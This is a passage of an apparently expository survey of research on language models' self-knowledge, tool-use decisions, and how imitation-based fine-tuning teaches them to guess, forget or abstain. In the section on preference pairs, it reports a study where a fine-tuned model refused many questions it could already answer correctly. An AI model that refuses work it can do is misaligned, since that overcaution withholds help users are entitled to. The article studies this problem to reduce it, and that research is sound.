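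Probe&Prefill still appeared to prevent many searches on some of these sets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, searches fell from 802 to 404 and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. But telling the model that tool use was mandatory reduced searches even more, to 367, and left accuracy at the original 26.0%. Many of the unnecessary searches evidently came from searching repeatedly on the same question, which a model can stop doing without sensing the limits of its own knowledge.

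A more direct way to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty is to compare models that know different things. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different pretraining data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 trivia questions that only it got right, and 0.408 on the 826 that only model B got right. B averaged 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model gave higher average scores to the questions it got right, but the difference was only about 0.06 or 0.07, too small to help much in deciding when to search.

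In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's success from another model's hidden states. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions on facts and mathematics. Probes trained on another model's hidden states mostly did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. The models had succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a prediction of one model's success was usually a good prediction of another's.

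The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions for all three models. The advantage was small, adding between 0.015 and 0.034 to the AUROC on trivia questions, averaged over layers, when the comparison included a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. There was no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense because a long calculation is hard for most models, while knowing a fact depends more on what a particular model absorbed in pretraining. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which is consistent with it coming from the model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a memory.

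*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) similarly concludes that its probes mostly read difficulty shared between models. It also found that P(True), which needs no probe, was better at detecting failures, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84. The probe has the advantage of working before the model answers.

A difficulty signal is still useful to an agent, since most questions that are hard for other models will be hard for it too. The signal is less reliable on questions where models differ. If the models in Ashuach and colleagues' study are typical, even a perfect record of which factual questions one model gets right would be wrong about another model on roughly a fifth of them.

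Probes that judge finished answers can also be misled when a model misjudges its own answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) examined cases where a model rejected its own correct answer or endorsed an incorrect one. Probes trained to detect correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. Such probes would do little to catch a misconception the model holds confidently.

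Hidden states may also reveal less beyond the visible text than probes suggest. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models generate answers in the usual way, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes on the hidden states. In another of the paper's tests, the model had to judge a claim about where an ant ended up after a series of moves on a grid, and the claim's wording gave no clue to whether it was true. A probe did better than the model's own output on short paths, scoring 0.70 against 0.59, but both were close to chance on paths too long for the model to follow silently.

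### Whether the model uses the signal

Even a signal specific to the model may not influence what it does. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test for common misconceptions. They counted a tool as unnecessary only if the model answered correctly in all ten attempts without it. By that strict standard, the models made the wrong choice about using a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B mostly used the calculator when it didn't need to, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to use it when it needed to.

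The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both were often accurate, although need was harder to predict on the factual questions. Each probe is a direction in the model's hidden-state space. At the final layer, just before the model starts its response, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so moving a hidden state toward "tool needed" would hardly change its score for "will call". Most of the model's wrong choices came on questions where the need probe was correct.

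Cheng and colleagues then let that probe decide, by forcing or blocking the tool call. The table compares the share of wrong choices with what a model would get by never using a tool, which follows from how often it needed one. (The last column covers all the questions and the other two a held-out 30%.)

| Model and questions | Model decides | Probe decides | Never use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
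| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38% | 15% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 29% | 16% | 28% |

The probe beat both alternatives every time, so it carries information about individual questions. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, however, removing the calculator alone was enough to get most of the improvement. On TruthfulQA, both models' choices were slightly worse than never searching.

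Cheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, in which the model recognizes that it needs a tool but doesn't act on it. The evidence is also consistent with the model never making that judgment. Its hidden states may contain clues to the question's difficulty that only the probe, trained on hundreds or thousands of labeled examples, combines into a judgment. Ferrando and colleagues have stronger evidence that the model itself uses the familiar-name features, because changing those features changed its behavior. For tool use, training may have to teach the model both to judge whether it needs a tool and to act on that judgment.

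## Why imitating demonstrations teaches models to guess

Whether a person should answer from memory, search or abstain depends on what that person knows. Suppose trainers ask skilled people to handle a few thousand questions, answering some from memory, looking up others and admitting they don't know the rest, and then use SFT to make the model respond as they did. The model sees only the questions and responses, so it learns to sound confident wherever those people had reason to be confident, even if it doesn't know the answer itself.

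### The argument

The case that this kind of training produces guessing has three premises:

1. The demonstrator and the model know different things.
2. The demonstrator decides whether to answer, search or abstain using knowledge that the training example doesn't record.
3. SFT pushes the model to match those decisions, whatever the model itself knows.

If all three hold, a model that learns well will act as though it had the demonstrator's knowledge.

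Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model gives to each demonstrated response. When the model can't predict which response is coming, it does best by giving each possible response a probability that matches how often it occurs. Suppose a demonstrator knows the birth month of every mathematician on a list, but the model hasn't learned any of them. The model does best by giving each month a probability of about one in twelve and "I don't know" a probability near zero, since the demonstrator never writes it. When a user asks about another mathematician whose birth month the model hasn't learned, it outputs a month more or less at random, without hedging, just as the demonstrator would have given the correct one.

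More generally, let x be a response and h something the demonstrator knew but the model can't see. The best imitator gives x the probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over every possible h. P(h) is how likely the model thinks h is, and P(x | h) is the chance that a demonstrator who knew h would respond with x. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, point out that sampling from this distribution is equivalent to a procedure with two steps: pick a possible h at random, then do what the demonstrator would do on learning that h was true. A perfect imitator therefore behaves like someone who makes up a fact and then forgets having made it up.

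In this example, the model correctly gives each month a probability of one in twelve, and it would be well calibrated if it reported that as its confidence. Its mistake is answering instead of abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, guessing a month scores about −2.7 points on average, and abstaining scores zero.

It helps surprisingly little if the demonstrator sometimes admits ignorance. Suppose the demonstrator knows 90 of 100 birth months and writes "I don't know" for the other ten, while the model knows 40 of those 90. Even if the model recognizes which 40 it knows, it can't tell which of the other 60 the demonstrator knew. It therefore copies the overall pattern and answers about 50 of them, despite recognizing that it doesn't know the answers, and gets about four right. With one point for each right answer and three points lost for each wrong one,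 it scores about 44 − 3 × 46 = −94. It would have scored 40 by abstaining on all 60.

### Learning from someone who can see more

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds call this problem the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent faces four doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked. One hides a reward of 2, the other two each hide a penalty of 2, and their positions change every time. The agent can't see behind the doors, so it should learn the combination and collect the reward of 1. Its teacher can see behind them and always goes through the door with the reward of 2. An agent that imitates this teacher picks one of the unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3.

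A demonstrator who already knows the answer has no reason to search or abstain, so the demonstrations include neither. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) similarly points out that an expert who already has the information never demonstrates how to explore to get it.

Weihs and colleagues prove more generally that, for any observation, the student's best imitation is the average of the teacher's actions over all the situations that look that way to the student. The proof assumes that the student can represent any policy and learns perfectly, so a bigger model or longer training won't remove the problem. RL afterward may not fix it either. A student that has learned to take the unlocked doors would have to unlearn that and then enter the right combination by luck, which is practically impossible if the combination is long.

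An agent that imitates a better-informed expert can also mistake its own choices for evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues describe two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so in every demonstration the opened box contains the prize. An imitator without that knowledge opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because every demonstration ended that way. A language model could make the same mistake with a birthday it has just invented. People who write an exact date have usually looked it up, so the model could treat the date as correct and base the rest of its answer on it. To avoid this, the imitator has to learn from the results of its actions without treating the actions themselves as evidence.

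If missing information causes the failure, supplying it should help. *RAIL* (2026) tested this with four imitation methods that had failed in four simulated environments, this time giving the student the same information as the teacher. All four methods then matched or nearly matched the teacher's performance in every environment.

With a language model, trainers can sometimes do this by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. But people rely on a lot of background knowledge without noticing, so it is hard to write it all down. If the trainers leave something out, the model learns to guess it instead of flagging that it is missing.

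### Chatbots and their teachers

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, with fine-tuning teaching it how to turn those facts into responses. One training example might ask for the genre of *Star Wars* and give the answer "sci-fi". The model already has that fact, so it learns only to answer when asked. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If "Solo" isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer anyway. The people who write the examples can't see the graph, so they can't tell which examples teach the model to guess.

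Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expands on Schulman's argument and limits it to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge, such as what commonly causes flu. The argument doesn't apply when the prompt contains the text to work from, as in summarizing or translating, or when the user wants fiction. According to Goldberg, when a training example contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model may memorize that one answer, which he considers harmless but not very useful, or it may generalize and learn to make things up.

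Imitation can also teach the opposite error when the demonstrator knows less than the model. If the demonstrator writes "I don't know" or looks up the answer to a question the model could have answered from memory, the model learns to withhold what it knows or to run searches it doesn't need. This is usually less dangerous than guessing, but it wastes time and money and can lead developers to underestimate their model. The same model can learn both errors. For example, a lawyer who knows little chemistry could teach it to guess about contracts and to say "I don't know" to chemistry questions it could have answered.

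For tool use, the argument applies to any difference in ability between the demonstrator and the model, not only to differences in the facts they know. Both may see the same multiplication problem and have a calculator, but differ in mental arithmetic. A demonstrator who uses the calculator to multiply 235 by 48 will teach most models to make a needless call, while one who works out 17 × 23 without it may teach a small model to write down a wrong answer.

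Using another language model as the demonstrator doesn't solve the problem. In 2023 many developers were training small models on the outputs of OpenAI's much larger ones, and Schulman predicted that the copies would learn to hallucinate more. Goldberg expected them also to abstain on questions they could answer if the larger model had abstained. The same problem arises when one agent copies another's searches. Wu and colleagues found that, in hindsight, GPT-OSS-120B should have searched on 61% of the entity questions and GPT-5.5 on 39%. Even if GPT-5.5 always made the best choice for itself, a GPT-OSS-120B that copied it would skip a search it needed on at least 22% of the questions.

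### Two objections

Readers raised two good objections in the comments on Goldberg's note. One was that OpenAI's results seemed to contradict the argument. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained with SFT and then with RL on people's preferences between responses. A chart in the paper shows that the version trained only with SFT hallucinated less than both the original GPT-3 and the versions also trained with RL. If imitation teaches guessing and RL cures it, the SFT-only version should have hallucinated more than both.

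But the chart covers "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a document, where a hallucination means adding information that the document doesn't contain. InstructGPT did this 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Both the person who wrote the demonstration and the model can see the document, so the argument doesn't predict that imitation will cause hallucinations on these tasks. Another reader noted that the chart combines models of several sizes, and that SFT did better than RL only for the largest model, by a small margin.

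There is also little reason to expect that kind of RL to discourage guessing. OpenAI's grader predicted which of two responses people would prefer. According to The Decoder, Schulman complained that it didn't usefully indicate how much better or more correct one answer was than another. So the InstructGPT results neither support the argument nor count against it.

The other objection was that, in the Han Solo example, a model that sees the question with the answer "Solo" might just learn what the film is called. Fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's weights, much as pretraining does, and nobody thinks that reading a film's name in pretraining teaches a model to lie.

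That can happen, but it doesn't help with the next film the model hasn't heard of. The objection still raises a testable question about what else changes in a model when it learns new facts through SFT.

### What learning new facts does to old ones

Gekhman and colleagues used their SLiCK labels to build training sets of equal size with different shares of facts unknown to PaLM 2-S, then fine-tuned the model on each set. The questions covered 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or which record label represents a musician. The test questions were about other facts of the same kinds, so memorizing the training answers couldn't help.

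The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the Known facts but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorized everything. The Unknown examples then noticeably lowered its accuracy, and the drop grew with their share of the training set.

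The researchers fitted a straight-line formula to results from all the training sets:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of Known facts that the model has learned so far, and u is the same for Unknown facts. If half the set is Unknown, learning all the Unknown facts should lower accuracy by a little over 4 points. Accuracy for such a set fell by about that much, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

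Much of the damage was to facts the model had known well. When the researchers trained it only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training only on HighlyKnown facts kept that accuracy above 98%, but it wasn't the best choice overall. Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model got right under some prompts but not others, gave nearly the same accuracy on HighlyKnown questions and 69.9% on MaybeKnown ones, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts.

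So both sides were partly right about the Han Solo example. A model can learn the fact, as the objectors said, but memorizing it isn't as harmless as Goldberg had supposed. Becker and colleagues, who varied the share of known claims in longer training examples, cite earlier studies with similar findings for long answers and for individual claims.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model on seven kinds of fact that were missing from the training data. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on these too, though their coefficient in the formula was 3.0 instead of 8.3. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming the founders of organizations. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was picking up a general habit of producing answers that aren't based on its existing knowledge.

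But the experiment couldn't directly show that habit, because the model answered every question both before and after the damage. Nothing in its training had shown it how to abstain. Its accuracy fell because it lost answers it used to get right, and it was already guessing on the questions it couldn't answer. To find out where the guesses come from, researchers have to change how people in the demonstrations respond to questions the model can't answer.

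### Where the guesses come from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn a separate answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can reduce its training error by learning what sort of response such questions tend to get. They call this response a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question. The averaging result predicts the same response if the model can't tell unfamiliar questions apart. Kang and colleagues expected a model to give its blind guess whenever a user asked about something unfamiliar.

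The first test of this used MMLU, an exam with four options per question. One model was trained on data with correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A second was trained on data where the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted toward an even split among the four letters and the second model's toward half B and half C. Nothing about a hard question makes B or C more likely to be correct, so the second model must have learned the pattern from the unfamiliar training examples.

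Their other test used trivia questions, with three versions of the training data:

| Response to unfamiliar training questions | What the model did as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | Gave more and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" | Said "I don't know" more and more often |
| A mixture, with as many "I don't know" responses overall but not matched to familiarity | Said "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |

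The last row is closest to what a human demonstrator provides. An honest demonstrator often answers "I don't know", but which questions get that answer has little to do with what the model knows. A model trained on these responses learns how to abstain and roughly how often, but not which questions it should abstain on.

The correct answers in the first row illustrate the original argument. A human reviewer would have approved the whole data set, but training on it still taught the model to respond to unfamiliar questions with something that looked like an answer.

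Goldberg concluded that trainers "must" use RL to get truthful answers, but these results suggest that is too strong. The model in the second row learned to abstain through SFT alone, because its trainers had first tested what it knew. RL can also teach guessing. Kang and colleagues used RL with two scoring schemes that gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0. A random guess among four options averages −1.75, which is better than −3 and worse than 0, so each model had learned the policy that scored higher under its scheme.

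Graders can also learn to guess blindly. The researchers trained models to judge whether answers were correct. These graders tended to approve answers they couldn't check if all the unfamiliar examples in training were correct, and to reject them if all those examples were wrong. A grader that approves answers it can't check would reward an agent for inventing obscure facts.

These experiments tested one fairly small model on short-answer questions, but they do measure how training changes a model's response to questions it can't answer, which is what the argument is about.

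### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues think something else is behind the errors that follow fine-tuning on new facts. They considered three explanations for the 15-point loss on known facts in their experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

- the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge;
- it had run out of room, so new facts pushed out old ones;
- the new facts had interfered with old facts about similar things.

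To separate these explanations, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model couldn't have known either kind of fact beforehand, and it learned all of them. If the damage came from practice at answering without knowledge, or from a lack of room, learning either kind should have done about the same harm.

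Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random codes made almost no difference, so the loss depended on the place names rather than the answers.

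The researchers then made two kinds of intermediate name by replacing one or two pieces of the name-like ones with random code. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. Each row of the table shows the effect of 10,000 new facts.

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
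|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores each fact as a link between a key and an answer. The key is the model's internal representation of a place. To look up a place, the model compares its key with all the stored keys and gives each country a score. Similar places have similar keys, so strengthening the link for one place also affects the scores for places like it.

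Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 5. If Milan's key has a similarity of 0.71 to Bergadena's, Milan's score for Greece rises by about 3.6. If Italy had been ahead by 3, the model will now place Milan in Greece. If the new fact were instead about an identifier whose key had a similarity of 0.45 to Milan's, Milan's score for Greece would rise by only about 2.3, and the model would still place Milan in Italy. The 5 and the 3 are illustrative. With many new facts, the changes toward different countries partly cancel out, but the net change tends to grow with the number of facts.

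This account gets the order of the four rows right, but it shouldn't be taken too literally. In the researchers' approximation, the risk to an old fact depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to it. With the measured similarities, this product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for ten thousand name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the name-like places. Either the similarity scores don't capture the overlap that matters or the formula leaves something out. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

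### Self-distillation

Interference suggests a remedy, which is to let the model learn new facts while holding the rest of its behavior still. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself:

1. They trained the model for one pass on Known facts, so that it learned the question-and-answer format.
2. They froze a copy of it to serve as the teacher.
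3. They continued training on Known and Unknown facts together, adding a penalty whenever the model's probabilities for the next piece of text moved away from the teacher's.

Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93% of the Unknown facts, compared with 95% under ordinary SFT. Methods that penalized changes to the weights instead of the output left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

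The penalty only needs to cover the most likely outputs. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying it to the teacher's 76 most probable pieces of text at each step cut the loss to about 3 points, while applying it to 76 random pieces left the loss at about 10. This makes sense if forgetting happens when one plausible country becomes more probable than another. The internal representations of real places also moved by only about 5% under self-distillation instead of 11%, which matches the effect of training on random identifiers.

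Trainers who don't want the model to learn the new facts can update only its attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. A model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the Unknown facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the known ones.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with responses written by an OpenAI model. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. The effect on realistic data may be modest, though, since accuracy with ordinary SFT ended only 2.6 points below where it started, a difference of about six of the test's 229 questions.

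### Forgetting is not the same as guessing

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. By that definition, a model with no information about Michael Batkin that names a sport for him isn't hallucinating. Their main tests contain only facts the model had learned well, and every question-and-answer training example, including those with random identifiers, gives an answer. The model never had a chance to abstain, so these experiments can't show whether training made it more likely to guess.

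Training on a million facts with random identifiers gives a model a great deal of practice at answering without knowledge, yet it did very little harm. This counts against Gekhman and colleagues' interpretation of their own results, that such practice makes a model worse at using the knowledge it has. Interference could also explain why the damage spread to other kinds of fact. Organizations, people and places often have similar names, and the damage was smaller for kinds of fact that weren't in the training data, which fits if they overlapped less. But this is still a conjecture, because the experiments with invented names covered only places and their countries.

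A habit of guessing could also produce the pattern in the table. Random identifiers don't look like anything a user would ask about, so the model could learn to make up countries for codes without changing how it answers questions about cities. The habit would then spread further as the names became more city-like. But this doesn't explain why the habit should override an answer as secure as Milan's, and the movement of the internal representations is also easier to explain by interference.

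Schulman's original point still holds, because it was about questions the model can't answer, and self-distillation doesn't address those. The teacher has just spent a full pass learning to answer every question it sees, and the penalty keeps the student close to the teacher. A model trained this way could remember where Milan is and still make up a country for a village it doesn't know about.

Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment does address them, and its results are hard to explain by interference. Two of their models saw the same number of "I don't know" responses, yet only the model whose responses had been matched to its own knowledge abstained more on unfamiliar questions. The best reading of the evidence is that the same training example can teach the model to answer when it doesn't know and, if training continues until the model memorizes the answer, can also disrupt what it knows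 about similar things.

The remedies also differ. Removing unknown facts from the training data prevents most of the forgetting, but every remaining question still gets an answer, so the data has no examples of what to do when the model doesn't have one. Removing them can also lower accuracy on facts the model knows less well. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones fell from around 16% to about 5%.

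Gekhman and colleagues kept the Unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 abstentions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the real answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, the score per 100 questions rises from −14 to 14. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, the model trained with "I don't know" answers still answers too often and would score higher by abstaining on every question.

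Relabeling also seemed to protect what the model knew. After 50 passes, accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was still 61.8%, although it answered slightly fewer questions. The model still learns by imitation, but the "I don't know" responses are now based on gaps in its own knowledge instead of a demonstrator's. The researchers knew where to put those responses only because they had already tested PaLM 2-S on every question.

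## Fitting supervised training data to what the model knows

Like Gekhman and colleagues, other researchers measure what the model knows before writing SFT responses to match. Their recipes differ in how reliable the model must be for an answer to stay in the training data, and in what response replaces the answer when the model isn't reliable enough.

### Saying "I don't know"

The early methods date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the results come from Llama models that are now several generations old. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer each training question once and labelled the question certain if the answer matched the reference. In the main version, every training example gave the correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model was sure. The reply was "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for the rest.

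A model trained like this still practices producing answers it doesn't know before learning to doubt them. The harm is probably small, because the researchers made only one pass through the data and models memorize unfamiliar facts slowly. But because the model expresses doubt only after answering, an agent would need extra software to detect "I am unsure" and start a search.

Zhang and colleagues scored models by ranking their answers by confidence and measuring how well the correct ones ranked above the wrong ones. On exam questions, a 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 68.9 out of 100 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also refused 95.9% of a set of questions with false premises, compared with 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. This second result is limited because the score counted only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have got 100%.

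Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of target response, using 8,000 trivia questions and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Suppose the model gets a question right in three attempts out of ten:

- "Absolute" training uses a plain correct answer, because 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.1.
- "Confidence" training uses the same answer with a preface, such as "I'm about 30% confident".
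- "Multisample" training turns the ten attempts into ten examples, three with a correct answer and seven with an apology for not being able to answer.

The table shows how often each model abstained on new trivia questions. The first column of results covers questions the model couldn't answer correctly before or after training, and the second covers those it got right before training.

| Method | Abstained, couldn't answer | Abstained, used to get right | Accuracy |
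|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Confidence, as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Multisample looks best at recognizing what the model doesn't know, but it also raises the accuracy threshold for answering. The researchers tested at a temperature of zero, where a model that has learned to abstain seven times in ten will abstain every time. This effectively moves the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.5, which would make a model abstain more both on questions it can answer and on those it can't. The Confidence versions kept the threshold at 0.1 and still raised justified abstentions by 11 to 13 points, while needless ones rose by less than 3. Their results are better evidence that the extra detail taught the model something about its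 own limits.

Yang and colleagues also trained a model on the same questions, but with reference answers in place of Absolute's apologies for unknown questions, which made up about a quarter of the data. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly, this model's accuracy fell to 87.7%. The Absolute model scored 95.9%, so changing only the responses to unknown questions prevented most of the loss in accuracy.

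### Over-refusal and preference pairs

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), who are not the team that studied the gap between knowing and doing, used a much stricter threshold in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They counted a question as known to Llama 2 7B only if all ten sampled answers were right. A question that the model answers correctly about 93% of the time has an even chance of meeting this threshold, which would suit an assistant whose wrong answers do about 14 times as much harm as its right answers do good. By this standard, 55% of the test questions were unknown.

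After SFT on these labels, the model refused 65% of the test questions, including 43% of those it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten. One likely reason is that every refusal in the training data used the same sentence, while the answers were all different. When a model's probability is split between refusing and several possible answers, the stock sentence can easily be the single most probable response.

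To correct this, Cheng and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from both responses.

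The researchers first ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on half the data, then sampled the model's responses to the other half to build preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). In these pairs, they ranked the model's own correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above its own wrong answer for unknown ones. They kept some SFT alongside DPO because a model trained with DPO alone sometimes couldn't write the refusal sentence properly.

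| Method | Right answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

DPO recovered the lost answers, but partly by making the model attempt more questions in general. Questions that were labeled unknown but that the model attempted anyway made up 16% of the test set after DPO, compared with 9% after SFT. On questions that people had typed into Google, which the training data didn't include, the order reversed, with SFT totaling 69.9% and DPO 66.5%.

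The totals also depend on the strict threshold, since they count a refusal as a success even on a question the model would get right nine times in ten. To avoid committing to one threshold, Cheng and colleagues combined the labels from all ten possible thresholds and stated the threshold in each prompt, so a developer could make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

### Long answers

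"I don't know" is a poor replacement for a long response in which the model knows nine claims out of ten. Becker and colleagues compared four ways to fit such responses to a model, using 3,468 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations:

- FLAME, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the human response with one from the base model whenever the prompt calls for facts. The assumption is that a model's own output stays within what it knows.
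- UNIT, which Tianyi Wu and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the human response but cuts claims that the model considers improbable.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's response and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the human response and cuts the claims that the base model can't recall consistently when questioned.

Becker and colleagues devised the last two. In one example, a response contained the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Recall Rewrite removed the figure because Qwen3-4B-Base gave 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. In 302 examples, the rewriter judged that too little was left to answer the prompt and wrote a refusal instead. The other responses shrank from an average of 18.5 claims to 16.5.

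The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each version of the data. They asked each trained model to describe 500 varied subjects, in a test called WildHalu, and to write 500 biographies. Other models split the responses into claims and checked them against web pages or Wikipedia. The factual score is the share of claims in a response that were supported, averaged over all responses, with a refusal counting as 100%.

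| Training data | WildHalu score | WildHalu refusals | Biography score | Biography refusals | Supported biography claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 74.4 | 2 | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 6 | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 |
| UNIT | 79.4 | 0 | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 1 | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 55 | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 |

FLAME made no difference, probably because a base model also makes things up, and FLAME trains it on what it made up. Recall Rewrite scored highest on both tests, but about 50 of its 76.4 points on biographies came from refusals. If refusals scored zero, it would get about 26, below the 33 for ordinary SFT.

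A fairer comparison uses the 248 people whom both models described. Recall Rewrite made an average of 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims about each person, while ordinary SFT made 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims. So 56% of Recall Rewrite's claims were true, compared with 49% for ordinary SFT, a much smaller improvement than in the headline scores. On WildHalu, the same comparison gives 84% for Recall Rewrite and 79% for ordinary SFT.

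The refusals were mostly well placed. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people. The model trained with ordinary SFT wrote biographies of 248 of them, and in 224 of those biographies fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision.

Whether it is worth losing true claims to avoid false ones depends on how much harm a false claim does. Across all the biographies, Recall Rewrite lost about 2,500 true claims and avoided about 7,000 false ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim does even half as much harm as a true one does good. On WildHalu, it lost about 1,900 true claims and avoided 1,300 false ones, so a false claim would have to do about one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good. By contrast, UNIT produced slightly more true claims than ordinary SFT on WildHalu,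 and fewer false ones.

### What makes a model use its refusals

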